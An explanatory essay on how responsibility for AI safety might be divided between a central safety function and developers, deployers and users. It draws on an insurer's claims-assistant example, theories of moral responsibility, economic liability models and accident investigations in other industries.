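# Who should be responsible for AI safety: one central function, or developers, deployers and users together

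## The two structures and what "responsibility" means

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. It includes choosing what a model learns from, trying to provoke it into dangerous answers before release, and watching how it behaves after release. Broadly, one body can take charge of this work, with authority over everyone else, or everyone who builds, sells and uses a system can look after their own part.

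The choice arises at two levels. Inside a company, managers decide whether to set up a separate safety department or leave safety to the teams that make the product. Between companies, the question is how to divide safety work along the AI supply chain, which consists of the firms and people that handle data, models and applications before they reach a user. Three parties matter most. The developer trains an AI model and offers it to others. The deployer puts an AI system into its own product or operations. The user gives the system instructions or acts on what it produces.

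### An insurer and its claims assistant

An insurer that wants help with household claims might rent a language model (software trained on a vast amount of writing to produce text) from an AI company, connect it to the insurer's policy documents and claims files, and write instructions for how it should behave. Claims staff would use the assistant to summarise files and draft decisions, and customers would use a chat version to report damage and ask what their policy covers. In this example, the AI company is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and staff and customers are both users. Claims staff can check a draft against the file, but customers mostly have to trust the answer they get.

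Safety work comes up at every stage of the assistant's life.

| Stage | Safety work | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Choosing and cleaning the data; teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Developer |
| Testing | Probing the model for dangerous abilities and common errors; trying the finished assistant on past claims | Developer for the model, insurer for the assistant |
| Integration | Supplying current policy documents; writing instructions; limiting what the assistant may decide alone | Insurer |
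| Operation | Logging errors; watching for changes after a model update; switching the assistant off | Insurer, with the developer's help for faults in the model |
| Use | Checking drafts against the file; reporting answers that look wrong | Claims staff, and customers so far as they can tell |

The split follows from what each party knows and can change. The AI company has never seen the insurer's policy wording, and the insurer cannot inspect the training data. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reviewed public comments on the same question, and its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) gives reasons for holding both developers and deployers accountable. Developers make the early decisions about a model and know things about it that others don't. Deployers choose the setting in which it is used, and some risks appear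 only there. A deployer that trains the model further can also fix its faults or make them worse. One commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers, arguing that their decisions affect society most. NTIA held that both should be accountable. It said developers should tell deployers the model's intended uses, and deployers should report back their refinements and the model's actual effects.

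### Structures inside a company and between companies

A central safety function is a separate unit that sets safety rules, tests systems and may have the power to stop a release. At the AI company in the example, this unit would run its own tests on each new model and could hold one back even if the product team objected. Embedded safety means the teams that research, build and ship the system do the safety work as part of their own jobs. The engineers who train the model also look for its dangerous failures, and the manager who wants to launch the product also judges whether it is safe enough.

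Hub-and-spoke combines the two structures. A small central unit sets the standards, and safety staff in each product team apply them. How central this is in practice probably depends a good deal on who decides those staff members' pay and promotion. The "three lines of defence" is a similar but more formal model, in which operating teams are responsible for risk, a separate function oversees them, and internal audit checks both.

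The insurer has to make the same choice for its own staff, and neither company's choice determines how they divide the work between them. The AI company might give a central unit a veto over every release, while its contract leaves it to the insurer to test the assistant on claims. Safety is then central inside the developer and distributed along the chain. Conversely, a law could make the developer answer for every harm its model contributes to, and the developer could respond by spreading the work across all its research teams, with no safety department.

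Evidence about one level therefore may not apply to the other. A chief executive can halt a team's work, inspect its records and reassign its staff. The AI company has no such power over the insurer and has to rely on contract terms, technical limits on its model and legal requirements.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who agree that the developer should be responsible for safety may still disagree about whether it should run the tests or pay when something goes wrong. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) separates these meanings by analysing the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, it distinguishes causal responsibility, role-responsibility (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral responsibility.

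They then divide moral responsibility into two kinds. An outcome is "attributable" to a party that caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask that party for its reasons. A party is morally "accountable" if it also failed in a duty or in the care it owed to others, and so deserves blame.

In politics and company governance, accountability more often means a duty to explain oneself. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) quotes Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. This is nearer to what Porter and colleagues call attributability. Several of the same researchers have since moved in this direction. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan,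 Porter and colleagues) bases moral responsibility on answerability, because safety engineers found the language of praise and blame too condemnatory. Someone can be answerable for a decision even if they had good reasons for it.

In practice, this leaves four questions about any harm: who caused it, whose job it was to prevent it, who has to account for it, and who is liable or to blame. The answers can differ widely, as they do in the case of the insurer's assistant.

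Suppose the insurer drops an exclusion for slow leaks from its household policy, but its engineers leave the old wording in the assistant's files beside the new. A slow leak then rots a customer's kitchen floor. When two documents conflict, the model tends to follow one and not mention the other. It drafts a refusal based on the old exclusion. A claims handler with sixty files to clear that day approves the draft, and the customer pays for a new floor.

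Several parties caused this. Porter and colleagues recommend a test that does not rank causes. Under it, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. The old document, the model's tendency and the handler's approval make up such a set, and if any one of them had been absent, the customer would presumably have received the money.

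The task of removing the old wording would have belonged to the insurer's engineers, if anyone had given it to them. The developer's task was to test for the model's tendency and warn customers about it, and the handler's was to check the draft. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have a task too, but they argue that it has no moral duties, because it cannot choose not to act as it does, and no legal duties, because no legal system treats it as a person.

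They also say that a fair task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The claims handler's task isn't achievable at sixty files a day. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who must deliver a product on time and also make it acceptably safe, which is a persistent worry about embedded safety. A central function reduces this conflict by giving the decision to someone without the deadline, but it does little for the claims handler, who works for another company.

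The insurer has to account to the customer, perhaps through a complaints manager who never handled the file. The developer may owe the insurer an explanation under their contract. The customer's claim for the money is also against the insurer, because the customer's contract is with the insurer and because, in common-law countries, an employer can be liable for its employees' wrongs even if it did nothing wrong itself. Whoever set the quota of sixty files might be mainly to blame.

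In practice, responsibility may well fall on the handler. Porter and colleagues call the nearest human a "moral crumple zone" when that person absorbs the blame for a wider failure, and a "liability sink" when they absorb the legal consequences. A handler who could not realistically have checked the draft does not meet Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility.

Legal liability can also fall on someone other than whoever should have done the safety work. Porter and colleagues try out their method on an invented scenario in which a crewless ship loses contact with its operator on shore and switches to autonomous steering. Salt covers its cameras, the AI collision-avoidance system fails to classify an approaching vessel in time, and sailors die. Tracing the software's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated, so a lawyer for the families may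 prefer to sue over the cameras. Who pays then depends partly on what is easiest to prove, which makes it a poor guide to who should have been testing the software.

### The problem of many hands

Everyone involved in the refused claim can point to somebody else. Thompson (1980), a political theorist writing about government officials, described this as the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual answers are to assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole. He thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and what they could have done differently.

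In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and listed it first among four barriers to accountability. The others are excusing software errors as unavoidable "bugs", blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor, and owning software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her analysis to machine learning. All four barriers can arise in the insurer's case, where a manager can tell the customer that "the system" made a mistake and that such systems always make some.

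AI adds contributors that an insurer may never hear of. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, list suppliers of training data, makers of open-source software tools and providers of cloud services, among others. They consider it infeasible to document every decision that could affect safety. They think it more useful to model the main relationships and look for particular faults, such as tasks that nobody is responsible for, tasks that two parties are responsible for, and tasks that the responsible party hasn't been told about.

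The kitchen floor case could involve all of these. Nobody had the job of deleting old documents. The developer and the insurer might both have had the job of testing for conflicting documents, with each relying on the other to do it. That would be diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem because others could act. The handler might not have known that catching such errors was part of the job.

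Thompson (2017), writing decades later in *Designing Responsibility*, is less confident that judging individuals is enough. He still rejects familiar excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which he argues cannot be valid because it would excuse everyone in turn and leave nobody responsible. But he concedes that even after every individual has received a fair share of blame, the total can fall well short of the harm.

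His remedy is for an organisation to appoint particular people in advance to oversee its structure, find defects in it, and make or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, it is clear who is to blame for the next failure. He notes the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people.

Overseers need enough independence to resist pressure and enough knowledge to spot problems early. Thompson admits that these needs conflict, since the most useful knowledge comes from years inside the organisation and from friendships with the people under review. A central safety unit is more independent but risks losing touch with the work, while embedded staff know the work but depend on the people doing it. Hub-and-spoke is meant to provide some independence and some knowledge of the work.

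His proposal supports having a named office with a clear duty, but it gives no reason to take safety tasks away from everyone else. It is also harder to apply between companies, where usually only a government or a contract that all parties accept could appoint such an overseer.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when no person or organisation can fairly or practically be held responsible for a harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines which learn would create more and more of these gaps. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, and so has control of it and takes responsibility for its normal use, while the manufacturer is responsible for defects. This arrangement no longer works when a machine rewrites its own rules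 while running.

Matthias gave the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the operator did not command it. Better programming would not solve the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error will unavoidably make some errors. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so he concluded that society had to find a new way to deal with the responsibility gap.

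The argument fits the insurer's assistant only in part. Suppose the rented model does not learn from claims and changes only when the developer issues a new version. Neither company can tell from the model's inner workings how it will treat a given letter, but both can still measure how often it makes mistakes.

Matthias argues that such statistics do not help with responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error. This looks like the weakest step in his argument, because an insurer that knows its assistant misreads two refusals in a hundred can have a second person check every refusal, and can be asked to explain itself if it does not. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

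Many critics accept that people sometimes escape responsibility for what machines do, but deny that the machines are the reason. Johnson separates two decisions that Matthias treats as one: using a system that nobody fully controls, and accepting that nobody will answer for it. People make both decisions, and the first does not require the second. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, note that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in blame long before machine learning, when many people contributed to an outcome (the problem of "many hands"). They think AI makes these gaps worse because opaque systems give more people an honest excuse. Llorca Albareda, in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI gap reduces entirely to many hands and the responsibility of groups.

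If that is right, assigning tasks properly would solve much of the problem. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that blame for the rest belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers or regulators. When nobody seems responsible, Gong (2025) proposes looking for whoever voluntarily made the choice that left the situation uncontrolled and expected to benefit from it. For the refused claim, that would be the insurer, which chose to automate drafting to save money, and perhaps the developer too.

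Part of the dispute is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, compared authors who treat it as a fact about a person's control and knowledge with authors who think it comes from the practice of holding one another responsible. They found that only the first group included authors who believe in responsibility gaps, which makes sense because a practice can change to cover new cases.

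The claim that most gaps come from badly assigned tasks rests on argument and constructed examples, not on a count of real accidents. It does explain the kitchen floor case, where someone could have deleted the old wording, passed on a warning or given the handler more time. A harder case would be an error that careful testing by both companies could not have revealed. Nobody may be to blame for that, but the law can still make someone pay through strict liability, which requires no fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying on liability rules alone, which they call "legal solutionism". One of their four gaps is that the people who design and use AI may not see preventing harm as their own job, or may lack the means or motive to do it.

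## What economic models predict when the cost of harm is shared

People and companies take more care to avoid costs they will pay themselves, so economists who study accidents start by asking who would pay. If three companies each pay a third of the cost of any harm, each has only a third of the full financial incentive to prevent it. If one company pays the whole cost, it has the full incentive and the other two have none. Which arrangement prevents more harm depends mainly on how much each company can reduce the risk and whether one company's precautions can substitute for another's.

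### Why a shared bill weakens everyone's effort

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups that produce one result together and divide it. "Moral hazard" means taking less care because someone else bears part of the cost. In the basic version, nobody can tell how hard each member worked, so each member's pay can depend only on the total. According to Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, moral hazard arises in these groups because the members' shares must add up to exactly what the group produced.

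A member will work as hard as the whole group would like only if they receive the full value of anything extra they produce, which is a share of 1. *Holmstrom (1999)*, a set of notes on his work, expresses the contradiction in two equations, one requiring each member's share of an extra unit to equal 1 and the other requiring all the shares to add up to 1. These cannot both hold in a group of two or more, whether the group is dividing a gain or a loss.

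A small model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a developer, a deployer and a user can each reduce an expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Party i makes an effort e_i, which cuts the expected harm by v_i × e_i. The number v_i measures how able that party is to reduce the risk. The effort costs e_i²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. A party that bears a share s_i of the harm keeps working until another unit would cost it more than it saves, which happens at

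e_i = s_i × v_i

The net gain is the harm that all three prevent, minus what their efforts cost:

net gain = sum of v_i² × (s_i − s_i²/2)

| Who bears the harm | Net gain with equal abilities (10, 10, 10) | Net gain with unequal abilities (10, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One party bears all of it (the ablest, if they differ) | 50 | 50 |
| Each bears a third | 83.3 | 30.6 |
| The best split that adds up to the harm | 83.3 (equal thirds) | 50.4 (about 92%, 8% and 0%) |
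| Each bears the whole harm | 150 | 55 |

When the three parties are equally able, splitting the cost of harm equally among them prevents as much harm as placing it all on one party, 100 units in each case. But one party working alone has to make an effort of 10, which costs 50, while three parties that each make an effort of 3.3 spend only 16.7 in total. Sharing costs less because each party's first units of effort cost less than later ones.

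The unequal case is closer to that of a dangerous ability that the developer can train out of a model, a deployer can partly filter and a user can hardly affect. Splitting the cost equally among the three takes two-thirds of the incentive to reduce harm away from the developer and gives it to parties that can do little to reduce it. The best split does less than 1% better than charging the developer the full cost. If the deployer and user were as able as each other to reduce harm, each would need to be about 63% as able as the developer for an equal split to do better than charging the developer alone.

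The result of charging one party for all the harm also depends on which party is chosen. In the unequal case, charging everything to the deployer gives a net gain of 4.5, and charging everything to the user gives 0.5. A government that did not know which of the three could best reduce the risk, and picked one at random, would get an average net gain of 18.3, compared with 30.6 from charging each party a third. So the better structure depends on who can reduce the risk and on whether the people choosing the structure know who that is.

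Making each party bear the whole harm gives the best result in both columns, but the payments collected add up to three times the harm. Holmstrom proposed a remedy of this kind, in which someone outside the team runs an incentive scheme whose payments do not balance. For this reason, he expected firms with partly separate owners and workers to do better than partnerships that divide everything among their members. For example, an AI company's owners could cancel the research, product and safety teams' bonuses after one serious failure and keep the money.

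Between companies, the outsider would probably have to be a government that fines each of them for the full harm. Paying the extra money to the victim could give them less reason to avoid the harm, because they might receive, for example, three times their loss.

Holmstrom's scheme also does not generally produce full effort from people who dislike risk, as Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*. Among schemes that do balance the budget, the one he found to work most widely is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member except one when the result is poor and which engineers seem unlikely to sign.

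The other solution is to monitor what each party does and base its rewards directly on that. A central safety function can do this within a company, but doing it between companies is much harder.

### When one party's work depends on another's

In the model above, an hour of the deployer's work is worth the same however much the developer does, which is often unrealistic. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considered teams of programmers and system administrators whose system fails or survives as a whole. He distinguished three cases by comparing them to a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work on its wall, only on the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, only on the highest one.

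The total effort case would describe the search for prompts that get a dangerous answer out of a model. An hour of searching adds to the list of known prompts whether the developer, a deployer or a user does it. Varian assumes that effort has diminishing returns, and finds that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work while everyone else free rides, and that the total is always too low. The party that does the work may also not be the one that could do it at the lowest cost. For example, a bank that fears a scandal might pay for testing that the developer could have done for half the price.

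A weakest-link problem arises when several companies hold copies of the same model and want to prevent theft. A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, so no company gains by guarding its own any better. The company that values security least relative to its cost therefore sets the level for all of them. Security falls as more companies with different costs join. Charging the most careful company for every theft would achieve little, since its extra security does not protect the other copies. A minimum standard for every holder addresses the problem directly. If the companies are identical, Varian finds no shortfall, because the level each chooses for itself is also best for the group.

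The best-shot model would fit inventing a test for whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon. If several companies publish such tests, everyone can use the best one and the others add little. It is cheapest for one capable body to do the work, which is an argument for a central laboratory. Left to themselves, the companies will probably leave the work to whichever of them needs the test most.

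Real safety work mixes these cases, even within one product. For the insurer's claims assistant, testing for wrong answers looks mostly like a total-effort problem, while access to customers' files is a weakest-link problem. A company could therefore centralise some tasks and spread others.

Varian also shows that when reliability depends on the sum of two parties' efforts, it is never higher if one moves first than if both move together, and it can be lower. The first party can choose to do nothing, knowing that the second will see this and step in. He advises that the party with less to gain relative to its costs go first. AI companies cannot easily follow that advice, because the developer has to train a model before anyone can deploy it.

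### Several checkers who rely on each other

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at a nuclear site could make it less secure. American officials and experts had wanted more guards at these sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Companies worried about errors often respond in a similar way, by adding another reviewer.

Suppose one careful checker misses 10% of errors. Three equally careful checkers whose mistakes were unrelated would together miss only 0.1%. But if each relaxes because the other two are there and misses half the errors, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is more than the single checker misses. The three do better than the single checker only if each misses less than about 46% of errors.

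Relaxing in this way is the second of Sagan's three mechanisms, as summarised in *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004). Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. He suspects that having so many reviewers contributed, but we can't tell from the crash alone. The first mechanism is a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats every safeguard at once. For example, three reviewers who all rely on the developer's published test results would tend to miss the same errors. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected.

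The size of this effect depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The team is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and completely ineffective with six. Bunn then assumed instead that each added guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Under that assumption, the team reaches about 92% with five guards and declines only slowly after that. With a 5% reduction, it rises to nearly 100%.

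Bunn found this version more plausible, since experienced operators employ large guard forces. He also pointed out that a bigger force can require two people to be present for any critical task. But no public data existed on how much guards relax, so he proposed measuring it in mock attacks. An AI company could similarly plant known errors in the material its reviewers check.

In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models a team of checkers who each choose how hard to look for errors and who all suffer the same punishment if an error gets through. Each added checker makes the others try less, but the system still becomes more reliable if, in effect, halving one's own misses a second time takes more effort than halving them the first time. If every halving takes the same effort, the larger team misses exactly as many errors as the smaller one, and if later halvings take less effort,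 it misses more.

The first condition seems most likely to hold for difficult reviews, where the last few errors are usually the hardest to find. Quick approval of an AI system's draft may be different, because most of the effort is in opening the file. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force and found that relaxed effort mostly wasted money, while common-mode failures could make security worse. That would make it more important to give reviewers different information and methods than to limit their number. Bystander experiments test whether people relax like this in practice.

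### What a court has to know

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi is known for the idea that the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a version in which a court doesn't have to work out which precautions were worthwhile. It only has to decide which party was best placed to compare the costs of accidents with the costs of avoiding them and to act on the result.

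This amounts to making the most able party pay for all the harm. It works well when the three parties' abilities are 10, 3 and 1, and badly when they are equal. Varian, citing the economist Steven Shavell, says that the cheapest-avoider rule is correct only in rather special circumstances, such as when the parties' efforts add up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and warns that any party that could reduce the harm but does not have to pay for it will do too little. It argues that current rules often expose the person who approves the last step to liability, while the designer of the software that supplied the wrong document escapes it.

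In the kitchen floor case, a court applying the test would compare the costs of deleting an old document, training the model to mention conflicts, and giving handlers fewer files. Deleting the document looks by far the cheapest, so the insurer should pay. A new kind of failure would be much harder to judge, because people may not yet know what would have prevented it or what that would have cost.

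According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo objected to this whole approach because courts in a changing world do not have the information to find which party could have avoided the harm at lower cost. He thought they should simply hold liable whoever caused it. That rule is simpler when one party caused the harm, but when an old document, a model's tendency and a hurried approval were all necessary, the court still has to choose whom to hold liable.

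Joint and several liability avoids part of this choice. It lets a victim harmed by several parties collect the full amount from any one of them found liable in court. That party can usually then claim from the others. Under the alternative, each party pays only its own share, and the victim goes without whatever a bankrupt or blameless party would have owed. *Attribution of Liability* (Faure, 2016) reports that most American states have moved towards separate shares, with exceptions such as intentional or environmental harm. European lawyers often defend the joint rule by arguing that wrongdoers, not victims, should bear the risk that one of the wrongdoers cannot pay.

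The joint rule can also improve safety. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) compares the two rules for a pair of firms that dump waste in the same landfill. It begins with negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required.

Their reasoning also applies to the insurer. Suppose that skipping a test saves the insurer 8 and adds 12 to the expected harm, and that the developer was careful. Under the joint rule, the insurer would owe the full 12, so it runs the test. If a court attributed half the extra harm to the careful developer, the insurer would owe only 6 and would save money by skipping the test. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that negligence with joint liability leads both firms to take proper care if the court sets the required level correctly and both can pay.

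The result is different under strict liability, which ignores how careful each firm was. If each firm pays in proportion to its waste, and damage grows faster as the waste builds up, then each pays for part of the damage from the other's extra waste. Both therefore dump too much, whether or not liability is joint. Correcting this runs into Holmstrom's problem again, because if each firm were charged for all the damage it adds, the two payments together would exceed the victim's loss.

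Negligence also suits weakest-link problems, where the system is only as strong as the effort of the company that does least. If one company must compensate the other for every failure, the second has no reason to make an effort. Varian shows that a standard of care for both can solve this. The court then has to know how much care was reasonable for each party, including how much testing an insurer should do on a model it cannot look inside. Under the joint rule, the victim doesn't have to argue about exact shares, but the defendants can still argue about them with each other afterwards.

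*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, proposes joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI. The proposal responds to a concern that jurors shift blame from the AI system to the user, who usually has less money than the deployer, so the victim may never receive the full sum. It would protect victims in such cases, but a user with savings could have to pay a bankrupt deployer's share.

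By contrast, international rules on nuclear accidents "channel" all liability to the licensed operator. Faure explains that victims cannot sue anyone else. This makes the court's job easy, but it exempts the reactor's designer, who may well be able to reduce the risk too.

### A developer, a specialist and a weak rule

Governments can also set minimum safety levels before any harm occurs, but they must decide whose work these apply to. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The two first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add. In this setup, safer products earn more, and each party's cost rises with the square of the safety it contributes.

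In the simplest version, the developer and the specialist have equal costs. If they split the revenue equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard anyway. The specialist then does all the safety work, barely breaks even and stops at 0.49, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe.

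The damage can be larger, because under the same formulas and equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and the unregulated level of 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every division of the revenue, except those where one side takes everything, some weak rule for the specialist alone backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

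Rules for both firms do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. These levels maximise their combined profit, but the firms cannot reach them by promise alone, because once the developer has done its part, the specialist earns more by doing less than it agreed. The rule holds both firms to these levels, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

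By contrast, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a minimum safety standard for either the developer or the firms using its AI never lowers total safety. One developer serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The firms pay for accidents and can buy extra safety training. The developer invests in safety because it can charge more for a safer model, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit to its customers. A very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. The analysis is much the same if the developer is also liable for accidents.

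The two models differ in how a deployer reacts to the safety it receives. The specialist in Laufer and colleagues' model adds a fixed amount to whatever the developer supplies, so if the developer supplies less, the product is less safe unless a rule forces the specialist to add more. Tsoy's firms top up to their own target, so a minimum below that target changes nothing. Which model is more realistic probably varies by industry. A hospital with its own safety standard would top up to it, while a small software firm might run the same few tests on any model it rents.

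### Bankruptcy, hidden information and catastrophe

A company cannot lose more than it owns, so if an accident would cost ten times a developer's assets, the developer will treat its share of the harm as a tenth, even if it is legally liable for more. In the three-party model, an able developer produces a net gain of 50 if it bears all the harm, but 9.5 if it can pay for only a tenth.

One firm's inability to pay can also make another careless, which Kornhauser and Revesz call a "domino" effect. Suppose a deployer has no money and a developer has 6 million, and together they face a bill of 10 million that more care by the developer would reduce to 8 million. Under the joint rule, the developer goes bankrupt either way, so taking care saves it nothing. If it owed only half, its bill would fall from 5 million to 4 million, and it might think the effort worthwhile. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude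 that neither rule is always better when firms may go bankrupt, because the joint rule gives the stronger incentive to a firm that can afford the whole bill.

Hidden information weakens the market's incentive to make models safer. Tsoy's developer can charge more for a safer model because its customers know how much it has invested. An insurer that cannot tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one has no reason to pay more for the well-tested one. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can see how safe the developer's model is and that the regulator can enforce a minimum safety standard. Real regulators would first need a test that measures safety well enough to enforce that standard.

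Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Laufer and colleagues reduce safety to a single number, which cannot distinguish a frequent small error from a rare disaster. For the worst harms, no company could pay the damages, and there might be no working court to award them. Faure notes that where liability gives a company no reason to prevent harm, other legal rules have to supply one. For a catastrophic risk, those rules have to take effect before release, when the developer may be the only party that knows how dangerous its model is.

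## What accident investigations in other industries found about safety departments

The economic models treat each company as a single decision-maker. In a real company, one person notices a problem, and another person with the power to stop the work has to hear about it and believe it. Official inquiries into large accidents often trace where such a warning went, and many recommend changing who safety staff report to. Critics and defenders of separate safety departments both rely on these inquiries, sometimes on the same one.

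### The case against a separate department

In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which researched how to control much more capable AI systems. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, suspected this was healthy. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, published in Hyperdimensional, he argued that organisations doing high-stakes engineering are generally safer if they do not rely solely on a separate safety team.

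Ball expects such a team to become an internal watchdog that engineers start to treat as an opponent. They work with it less and may dismiss even its correct warnings. The team can also drift from looking for hazards that no rule covers to enforcing rules and policing staff. It will probably miss some kinds of risk, because it stands outside most of a complex system and has too much to watch. Ball cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia as examples of ignored warnings, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident as examples of overlooked risks.

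Ball accepts that some central oversight is essential. He also admits that the Superalignment team did core research, and a reader objects in a comment on the essay that the team was never a watchdog. His argument therefore applies mainly to units that review other people's work, such as an office that approves releases.

Ball draws on Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (2015), Dekker and Pitzer ask why injury rates in many industries have stopped falling while large accidents still take companies by surprise. They partly blame safety bureaucracy, in which staff complete paperwork instead of assessing risks, managers are rewarded for low incident counts, and bad news stops reaching senior leaders. In 2008, two years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, BP warned that it had "too many risk processes" to manage effectively.

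A study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 found that construction sites that reported fewer incidents had more deaths. The correlation was −0.82, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, suggests that bosses at the low-reporting sites may not have wanted to hear bad news. This is a good reason not to judge safety by the number of reports, but a company with no safety department could make the same mistake.

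He also cites a survey in which experts rated safety measures in construction. They put written policies, record-keeping and emergency planning near the bottom, and support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement near the top. The survey did not test how these measures affected accidents.

Dekker would keep central safety work. He credits regulation and standard procedures with large improvements during the twentieth century, and recommends balancing bureaucratic control with safety managed by workers. His chapter *Creating an Effective Safety Department* describes an airline whose safety department was one person. This kept everyone else from treating safety as the department's problem, but a department that small may know too little about the company's risks or be unable to respond properly to an incident.

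### The case for one

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on several industrial disasters, starts by asking who a safety specialist works for. Suppose a refinery's safety engineer reports to the plant manager, whose bonus depends on output. To shut down a unit, the engineer has to persuade the manager to lose money. If the manager refuses, the engineer can only appeal to the manager's superiors, even though the manager decides the engineer's pay.

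Balu's thesis, which examines Hopkins's account of the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, describes a related problem in which people with commercial priorities can discount safety information as it travels up through operational managers. Hopkins proposes giving technical experts and safety specialists an independent, centralised reporting line. An engineer could still work at the refinery but would answer to a senior specialist at head office. This resembles hub-and-spoke, with the central unit deciding pay and promotion. According to Safety Solutions, he also wants a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose safe practices.

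In *Organising for Safety*, Hopkins argues that decentralised companies let production take precedence over safety, and that campaigns to change employees' attitudes seldom help. He thinks structure largely determines culture. *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) quotes an earlier paper in which he calls changing the way people think "nigh impossible". He says it is possible, though, to set up a structure that monitors compliance, even if staff consider the procedure redundant.

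Dekker would object to that last point, because he thinks safety depends on skilled people judging when a procedure doesn't fit. The disagreement is partly about how well anyone understands the hazard. When engineers have known for decades what makes a vessel explode, a worker who improvises is probably making a mistake, but with a new technology, that worker may be the first to notice that the procedure is wrong.

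David Woods, a researcher who advised the Columbia investigators, tried to design a department that would meet both sets of concerns. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes the usual failure as "cold water and an empty gun". The department raises doubts that delay the work but has little to offer when managers ask for help, so managers learn to leave it out.

Woods therefore wants a safety department to be independent enough to challenge senior managers, but also involved in everyday decisions such as granting exceptions to technical standards. It needs to know how people really do their work and use that knowledge to direct improvements. Woods acknowledges that these requirements conflict, much as Thompson did with his overseers. To protect its independence, the department would have its own funding and leaders chosen outside the normal chain of command. It would also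 have money to help other teams, for example by training them to respond to unexpected faults.

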